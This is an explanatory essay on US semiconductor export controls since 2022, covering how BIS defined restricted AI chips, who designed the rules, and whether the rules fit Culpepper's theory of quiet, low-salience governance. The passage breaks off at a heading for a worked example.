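# US Semiconductor Export Controls since 2022 as a Test of Quiet AI Governance

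## What do the chip export controls restrict, and what is quiet governance?

US semiconductor export controls require sellers to get a federal licence before sending certain advanced computer chips, or the machines that make them, to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, issued the main rules on 7 October 2022 and has revised them repeatedly since. The rules matter for artificial intelligence because these chips provide compute, the computing power used to train and run AI systems, and because China made no chips of equal quality when the rules came out.

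The controls are also one of the few real cases of quiet governance in AI. Quiet governance means rule-making by officials and specialists on an issue of low salience, meaning one that gets little attention from the general public and the mass media. A small group of officials and researchers worked out the 2022 rules with little public debate, weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The rules were public, though most voters had no particular reason to notice them. BIS published them in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and the New York Times reported them on the day of the announcement.

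### Why a handful of firms control AI's hardware

A chip is a small piece of silicon that can hold billions of tiny switches, called transistors. To make these, a chip factory, or fab, coats a silicon wafer, transfers a pattern onto it with ultraviolet light, and etches the pattern. The process can take two months and thousands of steps, according to *The United States Announces Export Controls to Restrict China’s Ability to Purchase*, a note on the 2022 rules in the American Journal of International Law.

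Modern AI systems need vast numbers of identical calculations that don't depend on each other's results. An AI chip uses its transistors differently from a laptop's main processor so that it can run many of these calculations at once, work with less precise numbers, and access memory faster. CSET's *AI Chips*, an April 2020 report from a Georgetown University research centre, estimates that AI chips are tens to thousands of times faster and more efficient than ordinary processors. A thousandfold gain equals about 26 years of improvement in ordinary chips at the historical rate. Older AI chips are also a poor substitute, since they raise costs and delays at least tenfold.

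CSET concluded from this that software, datasets and algorithms make poor targets for export controls, which leaves hardware. Anyone can copy a file, but very few fabs can make the best chips. Chips and computing time also make up 54% to 62% of total spending at the leading AI companies for which Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, has figures (*What you need to know about AI chips*, a November 2026 overview).

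The supply chain runs through five places.

- The United States dominates design. By late 2025 Nvidia alone accounted for about half of all AI chips sold and over 66% of the AI computing capacity in use. US firms also make the software that engineers everywhere, including in China, use to design chips.
- Taiwan does the manufacturing. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD all send their designs to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes nearly all leading-edge AI chips. TrendForce (2025), a market research firm, gave TSMC 71% of all contract chipmaking revenue in the third quarter of 2025. Samsung came second with 6.8%.
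- South Korea supplies most of the makers of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that feeds data to AI chips fast enough to keep them busy. The main producers are SK Hynix and Samsung, both Korean, and the American firm Micron.
- The Netherlands is home to ASML, the only company that makes extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns.
- Japan is home to Tokyo Electron, another maker of essential chipmaking equipment. US, Dutch and Japanese firms together control the equipment market.

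The main bottleneck in this supply chain changes over time. Epoch AI found that in 2025 the four largest AI chip designers used over 90% of the world's HBM and of the advanced packaging that joins memory to processor, but only about 12% of the advanced processor dies produced worldwide. Restricting memory that year would therefore have limited AI chips more than restricting processors.

In 2022 the United States made only about 12% of the world's chips, and none of the most advanced. Washington could not control the supply by checking shipments at its own ports, because the finished chips mostly left from Taiwan. But it did have leverage over the designs, the design software and the machines inside other countries' fabs.

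### How a licence requirement works

The legal basis for the controls is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives the President power to regulate exports of dual-use goods, those with both civilian and military uses. BIS administers the act. It lists controlled goods in the Commerce Control List and sets out which of them need a licence for which destinations.

Whether a licence requirement amounts to a ban depends on how BIS treats applications. Under a "presumption of denial", BIS refuses applications by default. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) notes that some lawyers regard this as effectively a ban. Under case-by-case review, an exporter has a real chance of approval. BIS can move a product from one treatment to the other by issuing a rule, without a new act of Congress, and it did so for Nvidia's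 H200 chip in January 2026.

Two other instruments extend the system. The Entity List, kept by BIS, names foreign organisations that can receive specified goods only under licence, so it restricts sales by buyer rather than by product. The foreign direct product rule extends US controls to goods made abroad with US technology, software or equipment. It can cover a chip that contains no American parts and never enters the US. This lets the US use its leverage over design software and machines to control chips from Taiwan.

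### The Huawei precedent

BIS first used these instruments together at scale against Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and telecoms equipment. Starting in May 2019, it added Huawei and more than 100 affiliates to the Entity List in stages. Its stated reason was Huawei's evasion of sanctions on Iran, not AI or chips. The listing covered even common off-the-shelf components and basic commercial software, according to *Commerce Tightens Huawei Restrictions, Aims to Close Loopholes*, an alert from the law firm Wiley.

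It also had a large gap. Huawei designed its own chips and paid foreign fabs to make them. Those fabs used American tools, but the foreign direct product rule in force at the time did not cover the chips, because it applied only if US law controlled both the American input and the finished product for national security reasons. Another Wiley alert, *Commerce Ramps Up Huawei Export Restrictions*, points out that relatively few products met that condition.

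So in May 2020 BIS amended the rule to cover chips that Huawei designed and had made abroad with specified US technology, as the Commerce Department announced in *Commerce Addresses Huawei’s Efforts to Undermine Entity List*. Huawei could still buy off-the-shelf chips from other companies. In August the department restricted those purchases too, by extending the rule to any transaction in which a listed Huawei company was the buyer, the end user or a middleman. BIS also added 38 more Huawei affiliates in 21 countries to the Entity List.

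The episode showed that the United States could restrict whose orders a Taiwanese fab filled. It also exposed a weakness in controls on named companies that controls on a whole country don't have, which is that a listed company can transfer part of its business to an unlisted one. In November 2020 Huawei sold its Honor business to a consortium backed by the Chinese government, and reportedly moved research teams and technology with it. BIS did not list Honor, which resumed dealing with American suppliers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025).

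### What the October 2022 rules covered

The October 2022 rules applied the Huawei method to all of China. They require a licence to send China chips above set performance thresholds, computers that contain such chips, and anything the seller knows will go into a Chinese supercomputer. They also cover chipmaking equipment, including parts and software, to keep China from making the chips itself. They bar "US persons", meaning American companies and individuals, from supporting the production of advanced chips in China without a licence, and support includes servicing a machine or arranging a shipment. New foreign direct product rules extend the chip and supercomputer controls to some goods made abroad, with a stricter version for 28 Chinese organisations on the Entity List. BIS reviews most applications under a presumption of denial. The main exception is equipment for fabs in China that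 belong to companies from the United States and certain other countries. Kannan and Rizvi (2022), in *What's in the Commerce Department's Recent Export Controls on Technology*, call the rules a "phase shift" in American thinking. The United States had previously aimed to stay a couple of generations ahead of rivals, but three weeks before the rules came out, National Security Adviser Jake Sullivan said the aim was now to keep "as large of a lead as possible".

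### Culpepper's theory of quiet politics

Specialists settled all this out of public view, and the best-known theory of such politics, from the political scientist Pepper Culpepper, suggests caution about welcoming that. His 2011 book *Quiet Politics and Business Power* compares how France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan regulate hostile takeovers, in which one company buys another against the wishes of its managers. In all four countries, managers of large firms got the rules they wanted, often against serious political opposition. Culpepper writes in the closing chapter, *Business Power and Democratic Politics*, that "business power goes down as political salience goes up."

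Quiet governance works roughly as follows. Officials have to regulate something technical that people at the firms understand best, so they defer to those people, appoint them to working groups, and let the groups frame the options. Journalists rely on the same people for explanations. Voters are not paying attention, so a politician who spends months fighting the firms gains nothing. *Quiet politics* (2011), a review of the book, describes one of its examples, the Dutch Peters Committee of 1997. A former chief executive chaired it, the association of companies that issue shares had seats, and unions had none. It produced forty recommendations for a voluntary code, which Dutch companies essentially ignored. This failed as self-regulation but worked very well for managers who wanted to keep their takeover defences.

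Once an issue becomes salient, these advantages shrink. Politicians can win votes by learning the details, reporters can sell stories about them, and deferring to experts is no longer acceptable. Culpepper's example is accounting firms' conflicts of interest, which the Enron scandal exposed.

The original evidence is a set of case studies in one field, corporate governance, so it may not generalize to other fields. Later work supports at least part of the mechanism. Culpepper, Lee and Shandler (2026), in *In the Metaverse, Politicians Can Hear You Scream*, had people in France, Germany, Britain and the United States read news coverage of the 2018 Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained Facebook users' data. In every country, the coverage increased support for regulating technology firms and made the issue more important to people. Anger accounted for part of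 the increase in support. This is good evidence that scandal changes public opinion, but a survey experiment cannot establish whether public opinion then changes the rules.

Noisy politics does not guarantee lasting rules either. In the interview *Can corporate scandals reinvigorate democracy?* (Grossmann, 2026), Culpepper described how embarrassing emails from Goldman Sachs helped break a Senate filibuster against the Dodd-Frank financial reform in 2010. In 2018 the first Trump administration exempted more banks from some of the requirements, including Silicon Valley Bank, which had its own crisis in 2023. Culpepper expects regulation to increase quickly after a scandal, then slowly erode once people stop paying attention.

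### The case for quiet rule-making

Against this stands a case for letting specialists get on with it.

Speed is the easiest part to document. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) often uses an interim final rule, which takes legal effect before the public has commented on it. Its *Export Administration Regulations* (2020) amendment on Huawei took effect on 15 May 2020, with comments open until 14 July. Taking comments first, as is usual, would have given Huawei two more months to buy chips. That matters because Huawei did stockpile chips from TSMC, Samsung and others before a September 2020 deadline. The drawback is that officials hear about their mistakes after the rule is in force.

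Technical quality is less clear-cut. A chip control has to state exactly which chips it covers, in terms that engineers cannot easily design around, and a legislature bargaining in public seems unlikely to do that well. But Culpepper's managers rely on the same argument. If the firms hold most of the relevant knowledge, expert rule-making can become rule-making by the firms, with quality judged from their point of view.

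The last argument, which looks like the weakest of the three, is that quiet rules provoke rivals less. Some people in AI policy worry about an attention hazard, the risk that publicising a technology's importance leads rivals to pursue it harder. A technical regulation about circuit thresholds might cause less alarm in Beijing than a presidential speech about winning the AI race. But China already knew that chips matter, having announced in 2014 that it meant to build a world-leading chip industry by 2030. A government targeted by export controls will also read them closely whether or not American voters do, and China's commerce ministry responded to the October 2022 rules within three days. Still, a public challenge could lead a rival to spend more on a technology it already considers important, and Kannan and Rizvi asked in November 2022 whether the rules would produce a "Sputnik moment"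 for Chinese chipmaking.

### Five questions for judging the case

Put together, the theory and the case against it suggest five questions to ask of the chip controls.

1. Were the rules fast and technically sound? They had to take effect before Chinese buyers could stock up, and they had to stop the chips and machines that officials actually meant to stop. Frequent rewriting would count against their quality, although it would also show that specialists can correct a rule quickly.
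2. Did allied governments go along? ASML and Tokyo Electron could in principle develop equipment without US technology, which would put it beyond the foreign direct product rule, and sell it to China. Quiet talks may help a foreign government to agree without a fight at home. A deal that no parliament has debated may also be easier to drop.
3. Could BIS enforce the rules? The main problem is diversion, the movement of a controlled product to a buyer or country for which it was not licensed. An agency that voters never think about may find it hard to get the money and staff to prevent this.
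4. Did the rules survive a change of government? What one administration does by regulation the next can undo by regulation, and a policy that few voters have heard of has few defenders outside the capital.
5. What happened to the rival? The controls might have left China with less compute and weaker AI than it would otherwise have had. They might also have pushed China to build its own chip industry faster. Both could be true at once.

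If both sides of the argument are right, quiet rule-making should score well on speed and badly on durability. The other three criteria are harder to predict.

### Why did the firms lose in 2022?

Culpepper's theory is hard to apply to the October 2022 controls. Salience was low, the subject was highly technical, and the affected companies included some of the most capable in the world, so under the theory they should have got their way. Instead the government restricted sales by Nvidia and AMD, which it had warned privately at the end of August, and by American makers of chipmaking equipment. The equipment makers had a lot to lose. The Congressional Research Service reports that direct US exports of such equipment to China rose from $1.4 billion in 2014 to $6.8 billion in 2021. By 2024 they had fallen to $4.2 billion.

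Several explanations are possible, and more than one may be right. One is that the theory is about how much voters care, while in this case other parts of the state cared a great deal. Chips worried national security advisers in a way that rules on hostile takeovers rarely do. The 2018 act had also already given the executive the power to impose controls, so the companies had no bill to block in Congress.

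Alternatively, the companies may have lost only at first. Even in October 2022, the US government made concessions to business, such as a temporary general licence to protect supply chains and one-year licences for the Chinese operations of TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix. If quiet influence works through licences and revisions over several years, it would be premature to judge it by the first rule alone.

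*Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (Culpepper, 2021) argues that business influence in quiet settings depends on political deference to business expertise, and is open to challenge where businesses disagree among themselves. Disagreement is plausible here, since a ban that binds only American toolmakers helps their Dutch and Japanese competitors. An American toolmaker may therefore care more about extending the ban abroad than about stopping it. On expertise, Culpepper notes that groups other than business can also use quiet methods, as powerful unions do in Denmark. Officials who can get technical advice from outside the industry have much less reason to defer to it.

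## Who designed the 2022 rules, and how much public debate was there?

The officials behind the October 2022 rules had little need to defer to the chip industry because several had already studied its supply chain from the outside. They came from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a temporary body Congress set up to study what AI would mean for national security.

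### From a think tank to the White House

CSET opened in 2019 with a $55 million grant from Open Philanthropy, and Jason Matheny was its first director. The foundation is close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and worries a lot about advanced AI. CSET's researchers argued for chip controls publicly, under their own names. Saif Khan co-wrote the April 2020 report *AI Chips*. Ben Buchanan, a Georgetown professor, argued in Foreign Affairs magazine that computing power mattered more than data in the competition over AI. According to The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), which draws on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials, Khan, Buchanan and their colleague Tarun Chhabra co-wrote reports urging the United States and its allies to tighten control over chips and chipmaking equipment.

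The commission came to the same view. Chris McGuire, a State Department official on loan, led its research. He told The Wire China that he and others realised "we had a chokepoint in the semiconductor supply chain", and that the first Trump administration had shown with Huawei that the government had the legal tools to use it. In 2021 the commission recommended export controls on China in a 750-page report to Congress, so the basic idea was in print well before the rule came out.

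By 2021 all five had joined the Biden administration. The Carnegie Endowment's *Implementing the Biden Administration’s China Strategy* (2026), a history of the administration's China policy, describes their roles. Matheny oversaw technology policy from a post shared between the National Security Council (NSC), which coordinates foreign and defence policy for the President, and the White House science office. Chhabra ran the NSC's technology directorate. McGuire joined Chhabra's team, and together with the NSC's international economics staff they identified the chokepoints and the legal powers that could be used to control them. During the presidential transition, officials had given the group its first task, controls on chipmaking equipment. The controls on AI chips were an extension of that plan.

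### Independent experts or a faction?

On a friendly reading, this is how expert government should work. The researchers published their arguments, critics could answer them, and an elected president hired the researchers and made the decision himself. The researchers also gave the government technical judgement that did not depend on Nvidia. In 2025, a former official complaining about staff cuts compared running chip controls without such people to building "a nonproliferation regime with no physicists".

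Davis (2025), in the opinion essay *DeepSeek vs Deep State*, criticizes the CSET alumni as a "clique" that grew out of effective altruism, took up posts across the foreign policy establishment and pushed through its signature policy with almost no accountability. He contrasts them with investors who had bet on ever-growing demand for chips. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model in January 2025 that had reportedly needed much less compute, those investors lost money within days as Nvidia's share price fell from $144 to $118. Davis argues that the advisers lost nothing despite making a similar bet with national policy, and that voters who had never heard of them could hardly vote them out.

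Davis is right about the voters, although the same is true of most specialists who write regulations. Other parts of his essay are weaker. He infers the group's influence largely from where its members had worked and what they had written. He also expected them to keep their place in Washington "come what may", but within months the second Trump administration had closed the NSC directorate that Chhabra used to run. Davis also argues that the controls backfired, which is a separate question from who wrote them.

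The friendly reading has problems that Davis doesn't dwell on. CSET was independent of the chip industry, but it owed its start to a single funder with strong views about AI. Carnegie Endowment researchers also report that the NSC used informal channels to the leading AI labs when it assessed the risks. American labs stand to gain if their Chinese competitors run short of chips. There is no evidence here that the labs shaped the rule, but officials who avoid relying on one industry can end up relying on its customers, and Culpepper's worry about deference would apply to that reliance too.

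### The dispute over breadth

In the summer of 2021 the NSC's Principals Committee, made up of cabinet-level officials, approved an internal technology strategy paper that set out the approach. An initial plan for the controls was ready by late 2021. Officials did much of the work in "relative secrecy", according to the Carnegie Endowment history, because they did not want China to see how far they meant to go.

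By late 2021, the plan was far enough along to influence policy on Russia. As Russian troops massed on the Ukrainian border, Sullivan reportedly asked at a Christmas party why the United States wouldn't do to Russia what it was planning to do to China. The United States used the foreign direct product rule against Russia right after the invasion in February 2022, eight months before it used the rule against China as a whole.

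Agencies agreed that some controls were necessary but disagreed about how many. The NSC, the Pentagon, the State Department and the Energy Department wanted broad controls. The Commerce Department, which would have to issue the rule, was more cautious, as were the Treasury and the US Trade Representative.

The Treasury made the fullest case for restraint. Its leaders thought China would catch up anyway, and preferred that it do so using American technology, because dependence would give Washington leverage in later AI negotiations. They argued that a cut-off would push Beijing to build its own industry and might leave China equally capable and less dependent. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo leaned toward this view. The NSC side replied that Xi Jinping was already trying to replace American suppliers, whatever Washington did. If so, continued sales would give Washington no lasting leverage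 and would help China's military build better AI in the meantime. CSET and the commission had also argued that China would struggle to make the necessary equipment, which itself depended on American technology.

Biden sided with the NSC, though former officials remember mixed instructions. He told his staff to "use a scalpel" on the chip controls. According to four people who knew of his instructions, he said "Go for the jugular" about economic and technological competition with China in general.

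Raimondo's choice of Alan Estevez to run BIS is some evidence against the view that the Commerce Department was cautious. Estevez had spent more than 36 years in federal service, mainly at the Pentagon, where he had been chief logistician and a senior weapons buyer. He told an audience at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, that Raimondo had called to offer him the job, and that Ash Carter, the former defence secretary, called a week later to say he had better take it. Estevez said that he was not an export control lawyer and that Raimondo wanted him partly for his national security perspective.

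In CNAS's *A Conversation with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan F. Estevez* (2022), Estevez said nobody had ever asked him to balance security against trade, and that he did not coordinate with his trade counterpart at Commerce. This is hard to reconcile with a year of argument between economic and security agencies, unless officials above him did the balancing. That seems likely, because the Carnegie account describes a dispute among cabinet departments that Biden had to settle.

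It is less clear when Biden made the decision. The Wire China reports that he had signed off by early 2022, while the Carnegie Endowment history says internal debate and industry lobbying delayed the final decision. Both could be right if Biden approved the plan in principle and officials kept arguing about details. The rule came out about ten months after the first plan was ready. The process was slow even though the public was kept out, because most of the delay came from inside the government.

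### August to October 2022

By mid-2022, Nvidia was about to start full production of the H100, its most powerful AI chip, and officials wanted to act before Chinese companies could buy it. Talks with Japan and the Netherlands were moving slowly. The main events then followed in quick succession.

- In July, Estevez told committees in both the House and the Senate that he was reviewing policy on China.
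- On 2 August, House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. China sent almost 200 aircraft into the island's air defence zone within a week of her departure and fired missiles into the surrounding waters.
- On 26 August, the government privately told Nvidia that it now needed a licence to sell its A100 and H100 chips to China. AMD received a similar notice.
- On 1 September, news of these restrictions came out. Weeks of criticism and confusion followed, because outsiders could see only part of the policy, as CSIS's *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI* (2022) describes. CSIS is the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.
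- On 16 September, Sullivan gave his speech on keeping the largest possible lead.
- On 30 September, Chhabra took part in a public event on technology competition with China, Brookings Institution's *Global China* (2022).
- On Friday 7 October, BIS released the rule.

One official told the Carnegie Endowment that China's reaction to Pelosi's visit "enabled us to pull the trigger". Another told The Wire China that the controls were not a direct response to the military exercises, although the exercises made the need for speed clearer. When asked in October 2022 why the rule had come out that month, Estevez said only that the timing "just worked out, frankly" and that the rule was ready. These accounts are broadly consistent. The plan already existed, and the crisis weakened the diplomatic case for waiting.

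ArentFox Schiff's law firm note *US Drops New Export Controls* (2022) remarks that the people who write BIS regulations had been hard to reach for two weeks, and that the new controls explained why. The rule left almost no time to adjust. Controls on chipmaking equipment took effect on the day of release, six days before the rule appeared in the Federal Register. The restrictions on US persons followed on 12 October and the new foreign direct product rules on 21 October.

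### What officials said the rule was for

In the 2022 rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, the Bureau of Industry and Security justifies the controls by stating that China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to design and test nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, speed up military decisions, and monitor its own citizens without regard for human rights. The Bureau mentions AI repeatedly, but always as a tool for these purposes, and does not argue that AI itself was about to become far more powerful.

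According to the Carnegie Endowment history, the NSC team assumed that AI capabilities would rise exponentially with compute, so a small restriction early on would have large effects later. Biden officials saw limits on technology as an essential tool in a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work. These views also help explain Sullivan's new aim, since a lead of two generations would no longer be worth much if China could soon match the newest chips by joining together enough older ones.

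In a public interview in December 2024, Gregory Allen of CSIS asked Buchanan roughly whether officials had believed this in 2022 or had come to remember it that way after ChatGPT (CSIS, *International AI Policy*, 2024). Allen observed that a rule has to state the reasons that trigger the legal authority, but need not state every reason its writers had in mind. Buchanan stressed that the decision came before ChatGPT, when not everyone was paying attention to AI. He said he had been convinced of the importance of computing power since before he entered government, but declined to speak for his colleagues. He added that the military facts were indisputable and were "kind of all you need".

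Testimony from 2024 and 2026 deserves some caution because people tend to remember having been right. But Buchanan's Foreign Affairs article and the CSET reports predate the rule, and Sullivan's September 2022 speech listed computing among the most important technologies. The wider motive was therefore public, but it was missing from the rule itself, the only document with legal force.

Others had narrower reasons. Estevez said in October 2022 that BIS was acting "purely" for national security. In a 2026 interview, The Wire China's *Alan Estevez on Why Export Controls Work*, he said the aim was to slow the development of AI for military use in China, and compared having the best chips to having better radar. A security official who feared AGI and Estevez, a former weapons buyer concerned with military advantage, could support the same rule for different reasons. In a public debate, someone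 would probably have questioned them about the difference.

A third view is that the rule was really about economic competition. Emily Kilcrease, a former US trade official, told the New York Times Magazine that the United States had picked out areas in which China "should not advance", and that these areas would also drive future economic growth (Palmer, 2023, *'An Act of War'*). Dean Ball, a lead writer of the second Trump administration's AI plan, has called the military rationale "a nice lie people in DC have told themselves". Ball was not in the Biden administration, so this is his interpretation. When a questioner at CNAS put a milder version of this view to Estevez, he accepted that the rule would hurt a small part of China's economy, but pointed out that it left China free to make ordinary chips for washing machines and car airbags.

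Allen thinks allies would have been easier to persuade if the rule had explained why compute mattered so much. Buchanan doubted that anyone looks to "dense regulatory documents on export controls" for an explanation of the world, and thought foreign governments had probably paid more attention to Sullivan's speech.

### Why BIS did not have to ask first

The Administrative Procedure Act requires most US agencies to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and consider them before the rule takes effect, a process known as notice and comment. The U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* section for export controls, which comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, exempts work done under the 2018 act. With narrow exceptions, that work "shall not be subject to" the parts of the Administrative Procedure Act that govern rule-making and judicial review. BIS can therefore issue a binding rule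 without consulting anyone outside government, and a company that objects to the rule loses the usual legal route for challenging it in court.

Congress used to qualify this exemption. The earlier export statute, in the U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure and judicial review*, also exempted export rules from the procedure act, but it added that Congress intended such rules, where practicable, to be issued first as proposals with "meaningful opportunity for public comment before taking effect". The 2018 act repealed most of that statute, and its own section on procedure has no such sentence. It does require the President to notify the Senate Banking and House Foreign Affairs committees before changing the export regulations, and to explain why. Those committees were therefore entitled to advance notice of the October rule, although the public was not.

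There was also a slower route under section 1758 of the 2018 act, which covers "emerging and foundational" technologies and whose controls go through notice and comment. In the October rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security explains that it did not use section 1758 for the chipmaking equipment because of the "urgent need" to counter China's actions. Officials therefore chose to skip prior comment, as the law allowed. They also classed the rule as a foreign affairs matter, so it did not count as a "significant regulatory action" and was exempt from the White House review in which agencies set out costs and benefits. The agency estimated that the rule would generate 1,700 extra licence applications a year.

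Huawei's stockpiling in 2020 had shown that the urgency was real for chips and machines. The argument for urgency is weaker for the ban on US persons helping Chinese fabs. Three weeks after the release, Estevez conceded that the ban had "surprised a lot of people". When a Washington Post reporter asked whether dozens or hundreds of Americans had left their jobs because of it, he did not know. He said he had not meant to go after "the billing clerk" and promised clarification. Companies could have pointed out that problem in comments before the rule was issued.

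### How much attention did the rule get?

A poll from autumn 2022 on whether voters had heard of the rule would test its salience directly. Indirect evidence suggests that a small audience followed the rule closely.

That audience included most of the serious press. Reporters from the Financial Times, the New York Times, the Washington Post, Bloomberg and Politico all questioned Estevez at the CNAS event. New Left Review's *Circuits of War*, a critical essay that opens by likening the rule to a declaration of world war, exaggerates at best when it says "No news station reported on it". The essay itself quotes Martin Wolf, a Financial Times columnist, calling the controls "an act of economic warfare". But Wolf's readers don't represent the electorate as a whole. The long New York Times Magazine story by Palmer came out only in July 2023, nine months after the rule. The New York Times' *The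 Silicon Blockade*, a summary of that story, mentions 139 pages of "dense bureaucratic jargon" and the "relative obscurity" of the agency behind them. Estevez joked about this obscurity too, saying that before taking the job he had phoned the host of the CNAS event, who had written an article describing BIS as the most important agency nobody had ever heard of.

Congress held no public debate on the rule before it came out. Estevez had mentioned his China review at the July hearings, but that did not reveal what the review would lead to, and outsiders could not comment on the rule's text because they had not seen it.

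The rule also drew few public comments after it was issued. The Bureau of Industry and Security extended the comment deadline from 12 December 2022 to 31 January 2023 to give people more time to study the rule, and its docket lists 49 comments (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2022). That count understates business interest, because trade groups file on behalf of many companies, but it is still small for a policy that some observers were calling an act of war. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2023) commented on 13 January, three months after the rule took effect. So did the US-China Business Council, on behalf of nearly 280 companies (*USCBC Comments Regarding Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023).

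Some companies were much better prepared than others. Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor and Supercomputer-Related Export Controls and End-Use Controls* (2022), a law firm's alert, calls the rule "long-awaited". Estevez, who had every reason to play down the surprise, said that most of the rule was no complete shock to industry and that allied companies with fabs in China had known what was coming. The Wire China reports that the breadth of the controls surprised Nvidia, even though it had known for six weeks about the limits on its own best chips. It also reports that the White House began receiving many calls from alarmed companies and allies almost at once. ArentFox Schiff told its clients to expect "total chaos for a while". Specialists had expected controls but were surprised by how far the rule went.

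The firms lobbied hard. Officials told the Carnegie Endowment that the pushback from industry was "withering", and one called the campaign by firms such as Nvidia "scorched-earth". According to the same history, makers of chipmaking equipment were more supportive because they had less exposure to China. That is hard to believe, since they were selling billions of dollars' worth of equipment there. The Wire China also reports that the three largest American equipment makers hired a well-connected lobbyist and flooded Congress and federal agencies with letters.

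The toolmakers probably did approach officials differently from Nvidia. A person familiar with their discussions said they cooperated up to a point, persuaded many officials that "smart, targeted regulations" were possible, and kept a great deal of Chinese business as a result. A former senior Commerce official said Nvidia "wanted no line to be drawn" and might have had more say over where the line went if it had tried another approach. This is one side's view of a negotiation, but it fits Culpepper's theory fairly well, because the firms that offered expertise got more of what they wanted than the firm that fought the whole idea.

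The best argument against calling the rules quiet is that chips and China were already prominent public issues. Congress had just passed the CHIPS and Science Act, with about $52 billion for making chips in America. Sullivan (2022), in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, called it a bigger investment than the Manhattan Project in real terms. Toughness on China was popular in both parties. The first Trump administration had targeted Huawei and pressed the Dutch to keep ASML's best machines out of China, and Estevez sees his own work as a continuation of that. Members of both parties welcomed the October rule, and Republicans asked for more. In a 2023 review, Michael McCaul, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, accused BIS of too often putting the commercial interests of individual companies ahead of national security.

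There may have been little public debate partly because the two parties mostly agreed. That would also help explain why the firms lost. A public campaign would have been even worse for Nvidia, because it would have had to ask voters to support selling advanced chips to China.

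## How do the rules define a restricted chip, and why were they rewritten?

Nvidia never had to run that campaign because it could more easily change its chip to comply with the October 2022 rule. Within about a month, it had a version for China that fell just outside the rule's definition of a restricted chip. BIS rewrote the definition a year later, and Nvidia had new designs ready within weeks.

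### The 2022 test

The 2022 rule restricted a chip only if it met two conditions at once.

One criterion was processing power. An exporter took the number of operations a chip could perform per second, in trillions, and multiplied it by the bit length of those operations, the number of binary digits the chip uses for each number. A result of 4,800 or more met the threshold. A chip can usually perform more operations when the numbers are shorter, so multiplying by bit length puts different chips on one scale. The Bureau of Industry and Security gives the example of 600 trillion operations at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits, which both come to 4,800. In 2023 the agency refined this measure and named it total processing performance (TPP).

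The other was interconnect speed, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. The threshold was 600 gigabytes per second, not counting traffic to the chip's working memory. Training a large AI model is spread over thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so slow links leave the processors idle. A fast chip in a desktop computer doesn't need fast links to other chips, so this criterion presumably kept such chips out of the rule.

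Both numbers fit the A100, an Nvidia AI chip from 2020, almost exactly. Its TPP is 4,992 and its interconnect speed is 600.

A chip was restricted only if it met both conditions, so Nvidia could keep selling to China by designing chips that failed one of them. It sold the A800, a version of the A100 with slower links, and later the H800, a similar version of the newer H100. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* puts their interconnect speeds at 400 and 300 gigabytes per second, respectively. Nvidia did not reduce the chips' AI processing power, so the H800 had more than three times the rule's TPP threshold. CSIS concludes that BIS had overestimated interconnect speed as a chokepoint and underestimated how much a buyer could do with a larger number of weaker chips.

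CSIS also suggests that manufacturers could sell chips with configurable speeds and let customers raise the speed later. This is less convincing, because the 2022 rules already covered chips "programmable to have" the higher speed. Nvidia used a simpler method that was legal.

A separate part of the 2022 rule covered supercomputers, whatever chips they used. It defined a supercomputer as a system that can reach 100 petaflops at 64-bit precision, or 200 at 32-bit precision, within 41,600 cubic feet. A petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations per second.

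### The 2023 test

On 17 October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security dropped the interconnect condition, explaining that it had learned of other chips with "nearly comparable AI model training capability". It kept the 4,800 limit and added a second measure, performance density, which is total processing performance (TPP) divided by the relevant area of the chip in square millimetres. Only processor silicon with modern three-dimensional transistors counts towards the area, so attached memory doesn't.

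The density test is meant to stop buyers from replacing one big chip with several small ones. If Nvidia cut an A100 in half, each half would have a TPP of 2,496, well under the 4,800 threshold. But each would also have half the area, so its density would be unchanged and it would still need a licence. Quarters would avoid the restriction, because the density test starts at a TPP of 1,600, but the buyer would then need four times as many chips and the equipment to connect them.

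The text sets out these tiers for data-centre chips going to China. A chip that fits more than one row gets the strictest treatment.

| TPP | Performance density | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Licence, with a presumption of denial |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Licence, with a presumption of denial |
| 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 | Advance notice to BIS |
| 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 | Advance notice to BIS |
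| All other chips | | No licence under this control |

For chips in the notice tiers, BIS and other agencies have 25 days to decide whether the sale can go ahead without a licence. Chips not designed or marketed for data centres are exempt below a TPP of 4,800. Those at or above it, mostly powerful gaming cards, need only the advance notice.

Summaries of these tiers are often wrong. CSIS, for example, describes the change as a cut in the TPP threshold from 4,800 to 1,600, but a chip with a TPP of 1,600 is not controlled if its density is low enough. BIS contradicted the rule in the replies to public comments printed with it, telling one commenter that it was keeping the interconnect parameter, which the rule removes. Export Compliance Daily's *New BIS Chip Corrections Rule Updates Controls, Offers Guidance* (2024) reports that BIS issued a set of corrections in April 2024, along with another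 licence exception.

The 2023 rule also extended the licence requirement to more than 40 other countries, to make it harder to send chips on to China. BIS applies a presumption of approval to licence applications for most of these countries. Companies headquartered in China face the restrictions wherever they buy.

### A worked example

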